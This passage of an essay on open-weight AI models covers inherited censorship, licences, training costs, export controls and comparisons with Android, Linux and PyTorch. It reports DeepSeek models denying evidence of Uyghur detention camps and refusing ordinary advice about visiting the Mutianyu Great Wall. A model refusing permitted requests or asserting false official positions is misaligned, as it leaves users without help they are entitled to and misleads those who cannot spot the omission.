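A preference for wolves is much simpler than a political outlook, so these experiments don't show that censorship spreads in the same way. The start-up CTGT tested this more directly by training a student model on DeepSeek V4 Flash output intended to teach financial reasoning. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that the DeepSeek model's output stated that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the student's stated that evidence showed they existed. Across 152 pairs of questions, the student did not inherit its teacher's censorship.

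That result is encouraging for companies that want to learn from Chinese models, but it comes from one pair of models in a study by a company that sells distilled models. Tang and colleagues also cite two studies in which preferences passed between different model families through ordinary text, even after filtering. Text can express a preference in many more ways than numbers can, so using a different base model reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

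### Whether people notice and correct the slant

R1 1776 supports the view that a model's values can be changed with little data. Perplexity retrained R1 with only 40,000 prompts, a tiny amount compared with its original training, and released the new model for everyone to use. The computing was still expensive because R1 has almost 700 billion parameters, and Naseh and colleagues say that training a model of this size is beyond most academic budgets. Smaller models cost far less to retrain.

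Someone also has to repeat the correction for each new version. R1 1776 was based on the original R1, so it didn't help users who wanted the improvements in R1-0528, the update that CAISI found to be heavily censored. They had to retrain R1-0528 themselves, wait for someone else to do it, or accept its censored answers.

It is unknown how many users try to correct a model's slant, but public derivatives are few compared with downloads. According to figures Hugging Face published in August 2026, there was one Qwen derivative for every 13,500 downloads that year. Even if 99% of those downloads were automated, there would still be 135 non-automated downloads for each derivative, and most derivatives have nothing to do with politics. These counts exclude private fine-tunes, but it is reasonable to assume that most people leave a model's values unchanged.

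Pan and Xu argue that many users won't notice censorship in a model because it usually gives some kind of reply, whereas a blocked website is obviously blocked. People who already know about a banned subject can recognise a false answer, but people asking to learn about it cannot. Pan and Xu did not study users, so they have not measured how many miss the censorship. Their argument is much stronger for omissions and invented facts than for refusals, which anyone can see.

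Censorship can also appear unexpectedly. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for advice about visiting the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because rocks nearby carry an inscription praising Mao Zedong. A travel company might learn of such a refusal only when a customer complains. A company that uses the same model to write code faces much less risk of this.

These values do little to lock users in. They give people who notice them a reason to leave, and a company has to test any new model's answers, whoever made it. Repeating official positions doesn't let DeepSeek charge more for its model either. But the developer and the government that regulates it gain influence over what people read, and that influence lasts as long as people use the model, even in copies that are never updated.

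Asking models from different countries the same questions is an easy way to find many of these slants, because developers mostly censor topics that are sensitive in their own country. But it won't reveal slants that the models share. For example, GPT-4o and DeepSeek may both describe the Chinese government more favorably in Chinese than in English, so a company that serves Chinese speakers also needs to compare answers across languages.

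## Licences and the supply of new versions

Nobody can take away a downloaded model, but without updates it loses value as the world changes and rival models improve. Anyone who wants a better model depends on the few organisations that can pay to train one, on the licence they attach to it, and on governments that can forbid its release or use.

### How a frozen copy ages

A model has no information about events after its training, so a copy from early 2025 may give old tax rules or write code for outdated software libraries. Users can fix much of this by connecting the model to a search engine or adding current documents to their prompts, but they can do less to stop it from falling behind rival models as those improve.

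Qwen's page for its largest open model, released in August 2026, compares Qwen3.8-Max with the previous version. These are some of Alibaba's figures:

| Test | Qwen3.7-Max | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (DeepSWE 1.1) | 21.6 | 56.6 |
| Using many tools (Toolathlon Verified) | 49.7 | 72.5 |
| Working in a command-line terminal (Terminal Bench 2.1) | 74.5 | 86.6 |
| Understanding long texts (LongBench v2) | 65.3 | 66.3 |
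| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 92.4 | 92.6 |

A company would lose a great deal by staying one version behind if its software agents write code, but almost nothing if it uses the model to answer science questions.

*How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by the software-industry analyst firm RedMonk, argues that open models should be judged by whether they are good enough, not by whether they equal the best closed ones. By its account, they became good enough in 2026, when they matched the closed models that had made AI far more useful in November 2025. If that is right, a user whose work stays the same can keep using the same copy for years. An ageing model mainly hurts users whose competitors upgrade or who want to give it harder tasks.

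### The cost of training a replacement

Programmers who find a fault in open-source software can correct the faulty lines and share the fix, often within a day. A model's weights have no equivalent lines to edit. Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour and distillation can improve it somewhat, but neither is likely to make a year-old model match the best current one.

A rough estimate for the largest Qwen3.8 model shows the difference in scale. The number of calculations in a training run is about

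6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of training tokens. *N* is 95 billion for this model. Alibaba's page doesn't give *D*, but 45 trillion, the figure for Inkling's first stage of training, is a reasonable assumption. The run would then take about 2.6 × 10²⁵ calculations.

DeepSeek estimated that the chip time for training V3 in 2024 cost about $5.6 million. V3 uses 37 billion weights per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. At the same price per calculation, the Qwen run would cost about $44 million, roughly 100,000 times as much as the $426 fine-tune that Thinking Machines published.

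Even $44 million pays only for one successful run, not for staff, data, failed attempts or smaller experiments. This helps explain why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars. According to RedMonk, Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, told analysts in late 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it has an interest in closed models, but the remark describes a real problem for anyone who relies on free releases.

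### What the licences require

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences come from ordinary open-source software and impose very few conditions on users. Several developers have written stricter licences for their largest models.

| Licence | Who must display the model's name | Who needs the developer's permission |
|---|---|---|
| MIT (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | Nobody | Nobody |
| Apache 2.0 (Qwen3.8-27B, gpt-oss) | Nobody | Nobody |
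| Llama 3.1 | Anyone who distributes the model or a product containing it | Companies that had over 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model |
| Kimi K2 | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Nobody |
| Kimi K3 | The same, with some exemptions | Companies that sell access to models and have total revenue above $20 million in any 12 months |
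| Qwen3.8-Max | The same thresholds as Kimi K2 | Companies above a threshold of $50 million a year |

The MIT licence requires users to keep the copyright notice with any copy they pass on. Apache 2.0 also requires them to mark the files they have changed, and it includes a patent licence. Under the copy of Apache 2.0 on Hugging Face, an adapter developer can put different terms on its own changes, so a derivative may come with more restrictions than its base model.

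Meta's Llama 3.1 licence goes further by requiring products to show the words "Built with Llama". Anyone who distributes a model built from Llama, or trained on its output, must also begin the model's name with "Llama". Users must avoid everything on Meta's list of forbidden uses. Meta doesn't seem to have enforced the naming rule strictly, since DeepSeek's derivative DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B remained available even though its name begins with "DeepSeek".

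Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces, is the MIT licence with an added paragraph that requires very successful products to display "Kimi K2" prominently in their user interface. Companies pay no fee, but some might not want to advertise their supplier.

The K3 licence, from July 2026, is much stricter towards companies that rent out models (full text in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*). The stricter terms apply to any business that lets others send their own requests to a language model or fine-tune one. If that business and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over 12 months, it needs an agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3 or its derivatives. The limit counts all revenue, not just revenue from K3.

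A cloud company with yearly revenue of $25 million, $1 million of it from renting out models, would need an agreement. A bank a thousand times larger could run K3 for its own staff without one. If the bank used K3 to write to customers, that use would no longer count as internal, but at most the bank would have to display the model's name.

The blog Interconnected calls the $20 million limit "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it. Exploring ChatGPT cites a Reuters report that Moonshot is asking for up to 30% of revenue in some of these agreements. A developer can therefore start charging for a free model family by writing a fee into the licence for its next release.

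Hosts can avoid the fee by offering DeepSeek V4 Pro instead, which limits how much Moonshot can charge. But few customers who specifically want K3 can run a 2.8-trillion-parameter model themselves, so they will probably pay part of Moonshot's share through higher prices.

*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes similar terms for Alibaba's largest model. The 27-billion-parameter version is licensed under Apache 2.0, so a firm that can use the smaller model avoids the restrictions. *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?*, by Old Zhang's AI Learning, reports that MiniMax has a stricter rule for its M2.7 model, which forbids all commercial use without written permission.

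A company that hosts a model can impose restrictions that aren't in the model's licence. Databricks forbids customers of its Kimi service from using the models or their output to build competing models. The Kimi K3 licence has no such rule, so someone who downloads the weights has more freedom to distil K3 than a Databricks customer does.

### Whether new terms can affect old releases

Moonshot's stricter terms for K3 do not change the rights of people who already have K2. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) compares the K2 and K3 licences and shows that each release has its own. The naming clause for K2.5, released between them, refers specifically to "Kimi K2.5", as Willison noted when that model came out. Neither the K2 nor the K3 licence contains a clause letting Moonshot rewrite it later.

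Apache 2.0 offers the clearest protection because its copyright licence is expressly perpetual and irrevocable. The MIT licence uses neither word, so its permanence depends more on general law. Llama's licence lets Meta end the agreement if a user breaks its terms, and the user must then delete the model.

An unchanged licence can still become more expensive as a company grows. Llama's limit of 700 million users applies only to the month before the model's release, so a company that passes the limit later owes Meta nothing extra. K3's revenue limit applies to any 12 months, so a start-up could build a hosting business around K3 for free, then have to negotiate with Moonshot once its revenue passes $20 million. By then its customers would expect K3, which would strengthen Moonshot's bargaining position.

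Courts may not enforce all of these terms. RedMonk notes that it is legally unsettled whether copyright covers model weights. Large hosts will probably follow the licences anyway, because they have more to lose from a lawsuit than an anonymous user does and want a good relationship with the developer before its next release.

### How Meta and Alibaba changed course

Meta became slower to publish its models before it stopped publishing them. RedMonk counts no delay between announcement and release for Llama 2, and 96 days for Llama 3.1. Meta never released Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model. In spring 2026 it introduced Muse Spark as a closed model and described it as unsuitable for open release.

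Meta later promised to open Muse Spark, but had not done so when RedMonk published its analysis. In early August, Meta also announced Muse Glimmer, a smaller model distilled from Spark, and said it would soon release the weights under Apache 2.0. Before releasing them, it announced a newer version and made the same promise. A company that needed a successor to Llama could not base its plans on these statements.

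Llama's share of new projects had already fallen sharply before Meta turned to closed models, so that change can't have caused the decline. RedMonk cites a report in which Chinese open models rose from 4.5% of business use on the OpenRouter marketplace in early 2025 to 63% in mid-2026. Businesses on OpenRouter are a poor sample of all companies, but the rise suggests that they had little trouble finding another supplier.

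Alibaba reduced its open releases and then partly restored them. The Qwen code repository lists results for six open sizes of Qwen3.5, from 4 billion to 397 billion parameters, but only two of Qwen3.6, with 27 billion and 35 billion. Alibaba kept Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.7-Max closed. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes how Moonshot and Z.ai then competed for the lead among open models. Days after Moonshot introduced K3, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max, which became its first Max model with open weights.

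Competition may have persuaded Alibaba to reopen its best model, though the timing alone cannot prove it. The open model also has fewer features than the hosted version Alibaba sells. It handles only text and always reasons before it answers. The hosted version also accepts images, can skip the reasoning, includes built-in tools and handles a million tokens by default.

Few people can run the full model on their own machines. Its Hugging Face page showed 3,832 downloads in a month, whereas Llama 3.1 8B has averaged about 6.9 million. Most people who benefit from the open weights will do so through competing hosts or smaller models trained on its outputs. Alibaba therefore gives away models that a company can run on one machine and sets conditions on the model that mainly large hosts can run.

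In *Open weights are quietly closing up*, Alderson compares open models to generic medicines, which hold down the price of branded ones. Alderson expects closed laboratories to charge much more if competitive open releases stop. Open models already released would delay the increase, but they would hold prices down less and less as closed models improved.

### China's draft export controls

Governments, as well as developers, can stop new releases. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites a July Reuters report that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models (CNAS, 2026). The options included banning public release. Nine days after the report, President Xi Jinping called for more open-source AI.

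On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. The public could comment until 15 November, but a temporary duty to register exports of these technologies began immediately.

荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, explains that a model would be restricted if its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations, if it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or if it ranks among the world's ten most capable. By the estimate above, the largest Qwen3.8 model is probably below the training limit, but its 2.4 trillion parameters exceed the size limit. DeepSeek V4 Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters, but 荣 places it in the top ten. The controls don't cover either model because their weights are already public.

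The ministry's answers to reporters, in 新华网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), explain what would happen to a restricted model:

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Uses or shares technology that is already public | No control |
| Publishes a new model as open source | Automatic licence, almost immediately |
| Installs an unpublished model on its own cloud abroad | Licence, which can be automatic |
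| Installs an unpublished model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
| Offers access through an app, website or programming interface | No control |

The draft therefore favours open releases over private sales of the same technology. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, reports that the account also said AI companies could keep selling abroad as usual.

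Even an automatic licence gives the state a new power, because officials who grant it today could refuse it for a later model. A column in Singapore's Straits Times, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), similarly argues that Beijing is showing it could stop the releases, though it is not doing so now. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* also treats the draft as a possible shift away from China's long support for open models.

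Webster gives reasons why Beijing might hold back from restricting open releases. They bring Chinese companies attention, investment and cloud customers, and they undercut expensive American models at a time when the United States restricts China's access to chips. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change the policy, because the government already watches the Chinese internet closely. A model that made serious cyberattacks on China easier might change it. Webster wrote this before the draft, but the draft's easy terms for open releases fit Webster's account of a government trying to have both openness and control.

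### American proposals

In late July 2026, less than a week after K3's launch, the US treasury secretary and the White House science adviser raised the possibility of banning American companies from using Chinese models. They did so in response to accusations that Chinese developers had distilled American models. RedMonk describes these accusations as unsubstantiated.

Industry objected within days. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter, presents open weights as protection against dependence on a single supplier. By the end of the week, 235 companies had signed it, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. NVIDIA's support is unsurprising, since it sells more chips when more companies run their own models. Google and OpenAI had less obvious reasons to sign, because their best models are closed.

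Anthropic was not among the first signatories. It worries that authoritarian governments will use powerful AI for war and repression, but argues that this danger does not depend on whether a model has open weights or American customers. By that reasoning, banning business use would do little to reduce it. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that American rules against open models would leave the lead in such models to other countries.

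A US ban could not erase copies of K3, but it could stop law-abiding companies from using them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls on published models can still work at particular chokepoints. Cloud hosts are an obvious one because they are few, visible and easy to fine. Saving a copy of a Chinese model would protect an American company from decisions by Moonshot or the Chinese government, but not from a US ban.

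### Other suppliers

A user who lost access to new Chinese models would have several alternatives, most of them smaller or weaker. American open models include OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma, IBM's Granite, Nvidia's Nemotron and Thinking Machines' Inkling. RedMonk finds that the largest and best open models of 2026 were nearly all Chinese, with Inkling and Nemotron as exceptions. More American open models may follow. The American start-up Reflection AI raised $2 billion in 2025 to build them at the frontier, according to State of AI.

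A supplier's reasons for publishing models give some indication of whether it will continue. Nvidia profits when people buy chips to run Nemotron, and IBM sells consulting to companies that use Granite. Moonshot and DeepSeek have no comparable older business, though RedMonk says China supports its developers through measures such as an $8 billion national AI fund. A profitable core business does not guarantee further open releases. Meta closed its best model even though its advertising could pay for open models as easily in 2026 as in 2023.

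Europe has fewer suppliers. Mistral still publishes models, but Alderson notes that it has put varying conditions on commercial use. The Brussels think tank CFG warns that Europeans who adopt Chinese open models without scrutiny exchange one dependence for another. However, unlike customers of closed American services, they gain a copy that nobody can switch off.

Fully open models reduce dependence further, because their developers also publish the training data and code. Examples are OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Apertus, which Swiss universities and their national supercomputing centre released in 2025. If either project ended, another organisation could continue the work without guessing how the model was made.

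It would still have to pay for the training. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At DeepSeek's price per calculation, repeating that run would cost around $11 million. A government or a group of companies could afford this, but the resulting model would be much worse than K3 at difficult programming work.

Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, including 50 language models. Of the 40 model projects that disclose their method, 19 build on someone else's open model, 17 train from scratch and 4 do both. So more than half rely at least partly on another developer.

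## How Android, Linux and PyTorch are governed

People who expect open models to free their users often cite three open-source projects: Android, Google's operating system for phones; Linux, the kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware) inside Android and most web servers; and PyTorch, the software most researchers use to build and train models. Anyone may fork these projects, which means copying the code, changing it and developing the copy separately. But a fork can keep all the code and still lose things its users need. When Huawei lost access to Google's apps in 2019, it could still use all of Android's open code, yet many customers outside China stopped buying its phones.

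### Android

Google bought Android's original developer in 2005 and has run the project ever since. By 2018 Android was on about 80% of smart mobile devices, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €4.34 billion for illegal practices regarding Android mobile devices* (2018). Google publishes the code under the Apache 2.0 licence, so manufacturers can change it and sell the result without paying Google or publishing their changes. However, Google's *Legal notice* lists "Android" and its logo among the company's trademarks.

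Outsiders can propose changes to Android, but Google's engineers do most of the development. Google also decides which changes to accept and when to publish the code (Android Authority, *Google will develop the Android OS fully in private, and here's why*, 2025).

The open code covers only the basic features of a phone. It leaves out the Play Store, Google's other apps and the closed programming interfaces that many outside apps rely on. Manufacturers told the Commission that they had to have the Play Store because customers expected it and could not lawfully download it themselves. Google supplied it only to companies that signed its agreements:

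| Agreement | What the manufacturer promised | What it got in return | Result in the EU courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | To pre-install Google Search and the Chrome browser | A licence for the Play Store | Illegal |
| Anti-fragmentation | To sell no device with a version of Android that Google had not approved | The right to sign a distribution agreement | Illegal for devices without Google's apps |
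| Revenue sharing | To pre-install no rival search service on an agreed range of devices | Part of Google's advertising revenue | The lower court annulled the finding in 2022 |

The case ended on 2 July 2026, when the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected Google's appeal and confirmed a fine of €4.125 billion (*The Court of Justice upholds Google’s fine of around €4.1 billion*, 2026).

The anti-fragmentation agreement did the most to discourage forks, because it applied to everything a manufacturer sold. If a company sold 50 million phones a year with the Play Store, selling even one tablet that ran an Android fork would have broken the agreement and put the licence for all those phones at risk.

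Google argued that incompatible versions would fragment Android and damage its reputation. According to the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026), the lower court disagreed because Google could still require compatibility on devices that carried its apps, and could protect its reputation by refusing to let forks use its trademarks. Google's internal documents also showed that it had designed the agreements partly to deny incompatible forks a market.

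Amazon built the best-known fork of Android, Fire OS. It asked other manufacturers to make Fire OS devices, but six of the largest refused, telling Amazon that doing so would clearly breach their agreements with Google. Google argued that Fire OS had failed for several reasons, including its lack of the Play Store. The court accepted that there could be other causes, but noted that Google's policies had contributed to those causes. The gap between Google's closed interfaces and the open code had also widened throughout the period, and apps did not work properly without those interfaces.

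Amazon's later history suggests that the missing apps mattered at least as much as the agreements. Amazon sold its own tablets with Fire OS for years, and no agreement stopped it. TechSpot's *Amazon's new Alexa tablets ditch Fire OS for regular Android* (2026) calls the choice of apps a longstanding limitation of those tablets. In October 2026 Amazon launched its first tablets with Google's version of Android. Sattelberg (2026), in *Amazon's new Alexa Tablets are an iPad-inspired reboot*, notes that they include the Play Store, which Amazon's tablets had lacked for more than a decade.

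A fork can also fall behind the original project. Amazon's *Fire OS Overview* lists several Fire TV devices from 2025 that still use a version of Fire OS based on Android 11, which Google released in 2020. For one inexpensive streaming stick, Amazon switched to Vega, its own Linux-based system. According to Android Authority's *Amazon confirms it is not giving up on Android for Fire TV* (2025), Vega needs less memory and makes pirate apps harder to install, and Amazon says it will keep Fire OS as well.

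The Commission's decision made forking less risky in Europe. Google announced in *Complying with the EC’s Android decision* that manufacturers with a licence for its apps could also sell forked devices in the European Economic Area. It also introduced a fee for the apps. A manufacturer no longer risked losing Google's apps on its other phones by selling a forked one, but the forked phone still came without the Play Store.

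### Huawei's departure from Google's Android

The US government put Huawei on a trade blacklist in May 2019, which left it no choice about leaving Google's version of Android. Google then suspended business with Huawei that involved transferring hardware, software or technical services, except those publicly available under open-source licences (Reuters, *Google suspends some business with Huawei after Trump blacklist*, 2019). Phones that people already owned kept the Play Store, but new models would lose access to it, along with Gmail and YouTube.

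Huawei's results in the second quarter of 2020 show roughly how much those apps mattered to the company. Its sales rose 8% in China, where Google's apps had never mattered, while its shipments to other countries fell 27% (Fortune, 2020). Some of the difference came from the pandemic, because China's economy recovered first. In Europe, Android Authority reports, Huawei's shipments fell 43% over the year and its market share fell from 19% to 12%.

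Huawei's much larger losses in 2021 are weaker evidence about Android. PhoneArena's *U.S. bans lead to a decline of over 81%* reports that Huawei shipped 188.5 million phones worldwide in 2020 and 35 million in 2021. By then the United States had also cut Huawei off from advanced chips, and Huawei had sold its Honor brand, which shipped 39.8 million phones as an independent company in 2021. With Honor included in both years, shipments fell about 60%, and the chip ban probably caused much of that drop.

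Huawei spent years building a replacement for Android. Early versions of its HarmonyOS could run Android apps, but HarmonyOS 5, released in October 2024, uses neither Android's open code nor the Linux kernel. *Huawei's homegrown HarmonyOS tops 100 million devices* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, gives Huawei's figures of over 100 million devices and more than 460,000 applications and services. TechNode's *Huawei’s native HarmonyOS tops 100 million installations, third-party tracker estimates* (2026) cites an outside estimate that also exceeds 100 million.

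So a company can leave Google's Android, but few could follow Huawei. Huawei had a huge home market that already managed without Google's apps, and it spent 121 billion yuan across all its research and development in the first half of 2026. A manufacturer that sells mainly in Europe has neither advantage.

### Google's tighter control since 2025

Google used to develop some parts of Android in public, including its Bluetooth software. In March 2025 it announced that all development would move to an internal copy of the code, which only companies licensed to ship Google's apps can see. Google said it wanted to stop spending time reconciling the public and internal copies. It still publishes finished code and, as 9to5Google reports, accepts outside contributions, but contributors without a licence now work from code that is weeks or months old.

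Google then cut code releases from four a year to two, according to Android Authority's *Google will now only release Android source code twice a year* (2026). Monthly security patches continue, but developers of a fork may wait up to about six months for a new feature that Google's partners could see during development.

Google also began to require Android app developers to identify themselves, under a plan it set out in *Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2026). From 30 September 2026, apps offered to users in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand through seven stores, including Samsung's and Xiaomi's, had to come from registered developers. Google plans to extend the rule worldwide in 2027.

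*Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a way around the planned block on unregistered apps, in which the user changes a setting, restarts the phone and waits 24 hours. Someone with a computer can install the app without waiting. Students and hobbyists can also share an app with up to 20 devices without showing identification or paying a fee. The campaign Keep Android Open therefore overstates the current plan when it warns of a block on every unregistered app with "no opt-out".

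The campaign is right about how much power Google has over phones made by other companies. Google enforces the rule through a new system service that it installs automatically on most Android devices, including ones people already own. The rule covers devices that Google has certified, so an uncertified phone running a forked version of Android is exempt, but it also lacks the Play Store.

Developers of open models work much as Google now does with Android. They build each version in private and publish it when they choose, and Alibaba offers some features of Qwen3.8-Max only through its hosted service. But users of an open model don't depend on anything like the Play Store. A downloaded Qwen model works without any Alibaba service, and Alibaba can't add a component to it later.

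### Linux

Linus Torvalds, who started Linux in 1991, still makes the final decision on changes to the main version. He also owns the trademark, and the non-profit that pays him, the Linux Foundation, manages it. But no single company employs most of the programmers, and nobody can change the licence alone.

That licence, version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), requires anyone who distributes a modified kernel to offer the recipients its source code on the same terms. Google must therefore publish its changes to the Linux kernel inside Android, although Apache 2.0 would let it keep changes to the rest of the system private. The duty applies only to distribution, so a cloud company that runs a modified kernel on its own servers can keep its changes secret.

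Contributors also keep the copyright in what they write. Anyone who wanted to make Linux closed or charge large companies for it would need the agreement of thousands of people. A model developer needs no such agreement, so Moonshot could choose much stricter terms for Kimi K3 than for K2.

To change Linux, a programmer emails the proposed change, or patch, to the maintainer of the relevant part, such as the code for wireless cards. The maintainer reviews the patch, often asks for corrections and, if satisfied, passes it to a more senior maintainer or directly to Torvalds. Torvalds accepts new features for two weeks, then mostly bug fixes for about seven more, and then releases a new version. Most maintainers earn their position through years of good work and usually keep it when they change employers.

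Companies pay for most of the work on Linux. In a 2017 report, the Linux Foundation credited Intel with 13.1% of recent changes and Red Hat with 7.2%, while programmers with no employer had written 8.2%. Huawei contributed the most changes to version 5.10, released in December 2020, with 8.9% by the count of the news site LWN, compared with 8.0% for Intel. In these counts, a corrected spelling mistake counts as much as a new driver (the software that operates a particular device). But no company is close to a majority in either count, and Huawei became the largest contributor to a version more than a year after the US government blacklisted it.

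Anyone can fork Linux, but they then have to do the maintenance that others were doing for them. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) describes how Intel and AMD each maintain the code that makes Linux work with their own chips. This benefits their customers and everyone else who uses the main version. The main kernel's internal design also changes constantly. When its programmers change an interface, they update the drivers in the main version that use it, but people who maintain drivers separately have to update them themselves.

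Google's engineers had changed how Android's Linux kernel saves battery power, and the Linux maintainers disliked the design. In early 2010 the maintainers removed Android's drivers from the main kernel because nobody was looking after them there. Android phones continued to work, but Google had to reapply its changes to each new kernel version itself. The two sides later agreed on ways to combine their work, and the drivers returned in 2012. Google had the resources to maintain its own version of the kernel but still found it worthwhile to rejoin the main project.

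### Red Hat and the sanctions on Russia

Red Hat, which belongs to IBM, sells support for its version of Linux, Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL). Two free systems, AlmaLinux and Rocky Linux, were built from RHEL's published source code as near-identical copies. In June 2023 Red Hat restricted the exact source code of RHEL to customers and partners. The public could still see the code of CentOS Stream, the version in which Red Hat prepares future releases.

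Red Hat says this complies with the GPL, which entitles only people who receive the program to its source code. They may also pass the source on, but Red Hat's contract allows it to cancel the subscriptions of customers who use them to redistribute the code. Those customers could keep and share the code they already had, but would get no future updates. Critics argued that this went against the spirit of the GPL, and some lawyers doubted that it complied with the license's terms.

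The copies of RHEL survived. Rocky Linux got the source code from other places that Red Hat's terms allowed, such as public container images. AlmaLinux stopped trying to match RHEL exactly and now aims only to run the same applications. SUSE, a German competitor, promised $10 million for a fork of RHEL, then joined Rocky's main sponsor and Oracle in an association to publish compatible source code. Red Hat could make copying harder, but most of RHEL came from projects it didn't own, and its rivals had the skill and the money to continue.

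In October 2024, Linux maintainers removed about a dozen people, nearly all with Russian email addresses, from the official maintainers list. The only reason given in the patch was "compliance requirements". Torvalds refused to reverse the change, and the kernel developer James Bottomley later explained that US sanctions restricted work with people employed by certain Russian companies. Removed maintainers could return if they documented that they did not work for such a company.

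The project kept the Russians' code, and everyone in Russia could still download, run and change Linux. But those maintainers lost their authority to review other people's changes, and some lost a reliable way to get their own accepted. Russia's digital ministry responded by proposing a separate Linux community with other willing countries. Huawei could keep contributing because the US blacklist it was on restricts exports of controlled technology and generally doesn't cover published open-source code. The sanctions on the Russian companies, by contrast, forbid many kinds of dealings with them.

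Neither Red Hat nor the US government could take away Linux code that people already had, and the same is true of open weights. But Linux is a poor comparison for the supply of new versions, because many companies write it together and any one of them could leave without ending it. If Alibaba stopped training Qwen, no group of outside maintainers could produce the next version.

### PyTorch

PyTorch began under one company's control, as most open models do. A team at Meta, then called Facebook, released it in early 2017 under a permissive licence that lets anyone modify it without publishing the changes. Meta owned the name and employed most of the main developers. For several years, an outsider's change usually reached the official version only after a Meta employee imported it into the company's internal systems.

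Most people in the field were then using Google's TensorFlow, which had been available since late 2015. In TensorFlow, a programmer described the whole calculation before running it, so errors could be hard to trace. PyTorch ran each line immediately, like an ordinary Python program. Horace He, then a student at Cornell University, counted papers at the computer-vision conference CVPR and found that 69% of those using either package in 2019 used PyTorch. A year earlier, PyTorch had been in the minority.

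Google adopted the same approach in TensorFlow 2.0 in September 2019, but users had to rewrite many older programs. Researchers who had to redo their work anyway could move to PyTorch with little extra effort. Companies already running TensorFlow products moved more slowly. Hugging Face's Transformers library supported both frameworks for years, then dropped TensorFlow in version 5, which the company began releasing in late 2025.

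TensorFlow's decline shows that a popular open project can lose its users. Google had money, a famous name and a head start of more than a year, but researchers still left for PyTorch because it was easier to use. Llama lost its lead in new derivatives in a similar way.

In September 2022 Meta transferred PyTorch to a new PyTorch Foundation within the Linux Foundation, which now owns the name. AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia joined Meta on its first board. Intel, IBM and Huawei became members the following year.

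The PyTorch Foundation separates business decisions from technical ones. Its board, whose main members pay for their seats, decides on budgets, events and marketing, while maintainers decide what goes into the code. Some maintainers look after one module, such as the support for a type of chip, and a small group of core maintainers settles disputes and sets the overall direction. Maintainers hold their positions as individuals, so a company can't buy one, but it can pay many engineers to work on PyTorch, some of whom will become maintainers.

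The economists Daniel Yue and Frank Nagle found that Meta contributed less to PyTorch after it transferred the project to a foundation, while outside companies contributed more. The increase came mainly from chipmakers, which want PyTorch to run well on their products and had less reason to hold back once Meta no longer controlled the project. Companies that only use PyTorch did not contribute noticeably more. Meta still employs many of the core developers, so it keeps some influence over the project, though less than before.

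Soumith Chintala, who helped create PyTorch and led it for years, left Meta in November 2025 and joined Thinking Machines. PyTorch continued without interruption. The PyTorch Foundation has also taken on related projects, including the inference engine vLLM in May 2025. When vLLM's developers later founded Inferact, the project stayed with the foundation.

Huawei built an alternative to PyTorch too, publishing its own training software, MindSpore, in 2020. But many customers already had programs written for PyTorch, so Huawei also maintains an extension that lets PyTorch run on its Ascend chips. A company that forked PyTorch would have to keep up with new features and chips, and with the many libraries tested only against the official version. An extension avoids most of that work, though Huawei still has to update it for each release.

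Meta gave up control of PyTorch by transferring it to a foundation, and a model developer could do the same with its brand and published weights. PyTorch's new owners could improve the code on the day they received it, with engineers whom the member companies already employed. To improve Alibaba's Qwen models, a foundation would also need the company's training data and code, and tens of millions of dollars for each large training run.

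### Why changes to weights rarely return to the original

Suppose an Intel engineer finds that some laptops lose their wireless connection after sleeping, and fixes this by changing ten lines of Linux. A maintainer can read those lines, see that they affect only one driver and accept them, and everyone gets the fix in the next version. Thousands of people can work this way at the same time because most changes touch different lines.

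When a hospital fine-tunes Qwen to read radiology reports, the training slightly changes millions of the model's weights. Alibaba could not read the new weights to find out what else the training had changed. Two sets of changes can also conflict even when their purposes are unrelated. If a weight starts at 0.50, the hospital's training might raise it to 0.70 while a law firm's lowers it to 0.30. Averaging the two gives 0.50, which erases both changes. More careful merging methods keep the largest changes and resolve some conflicts. Adapter developers have made useful models with these methods, but they still have to test the merged model on everything it is supposed to do.

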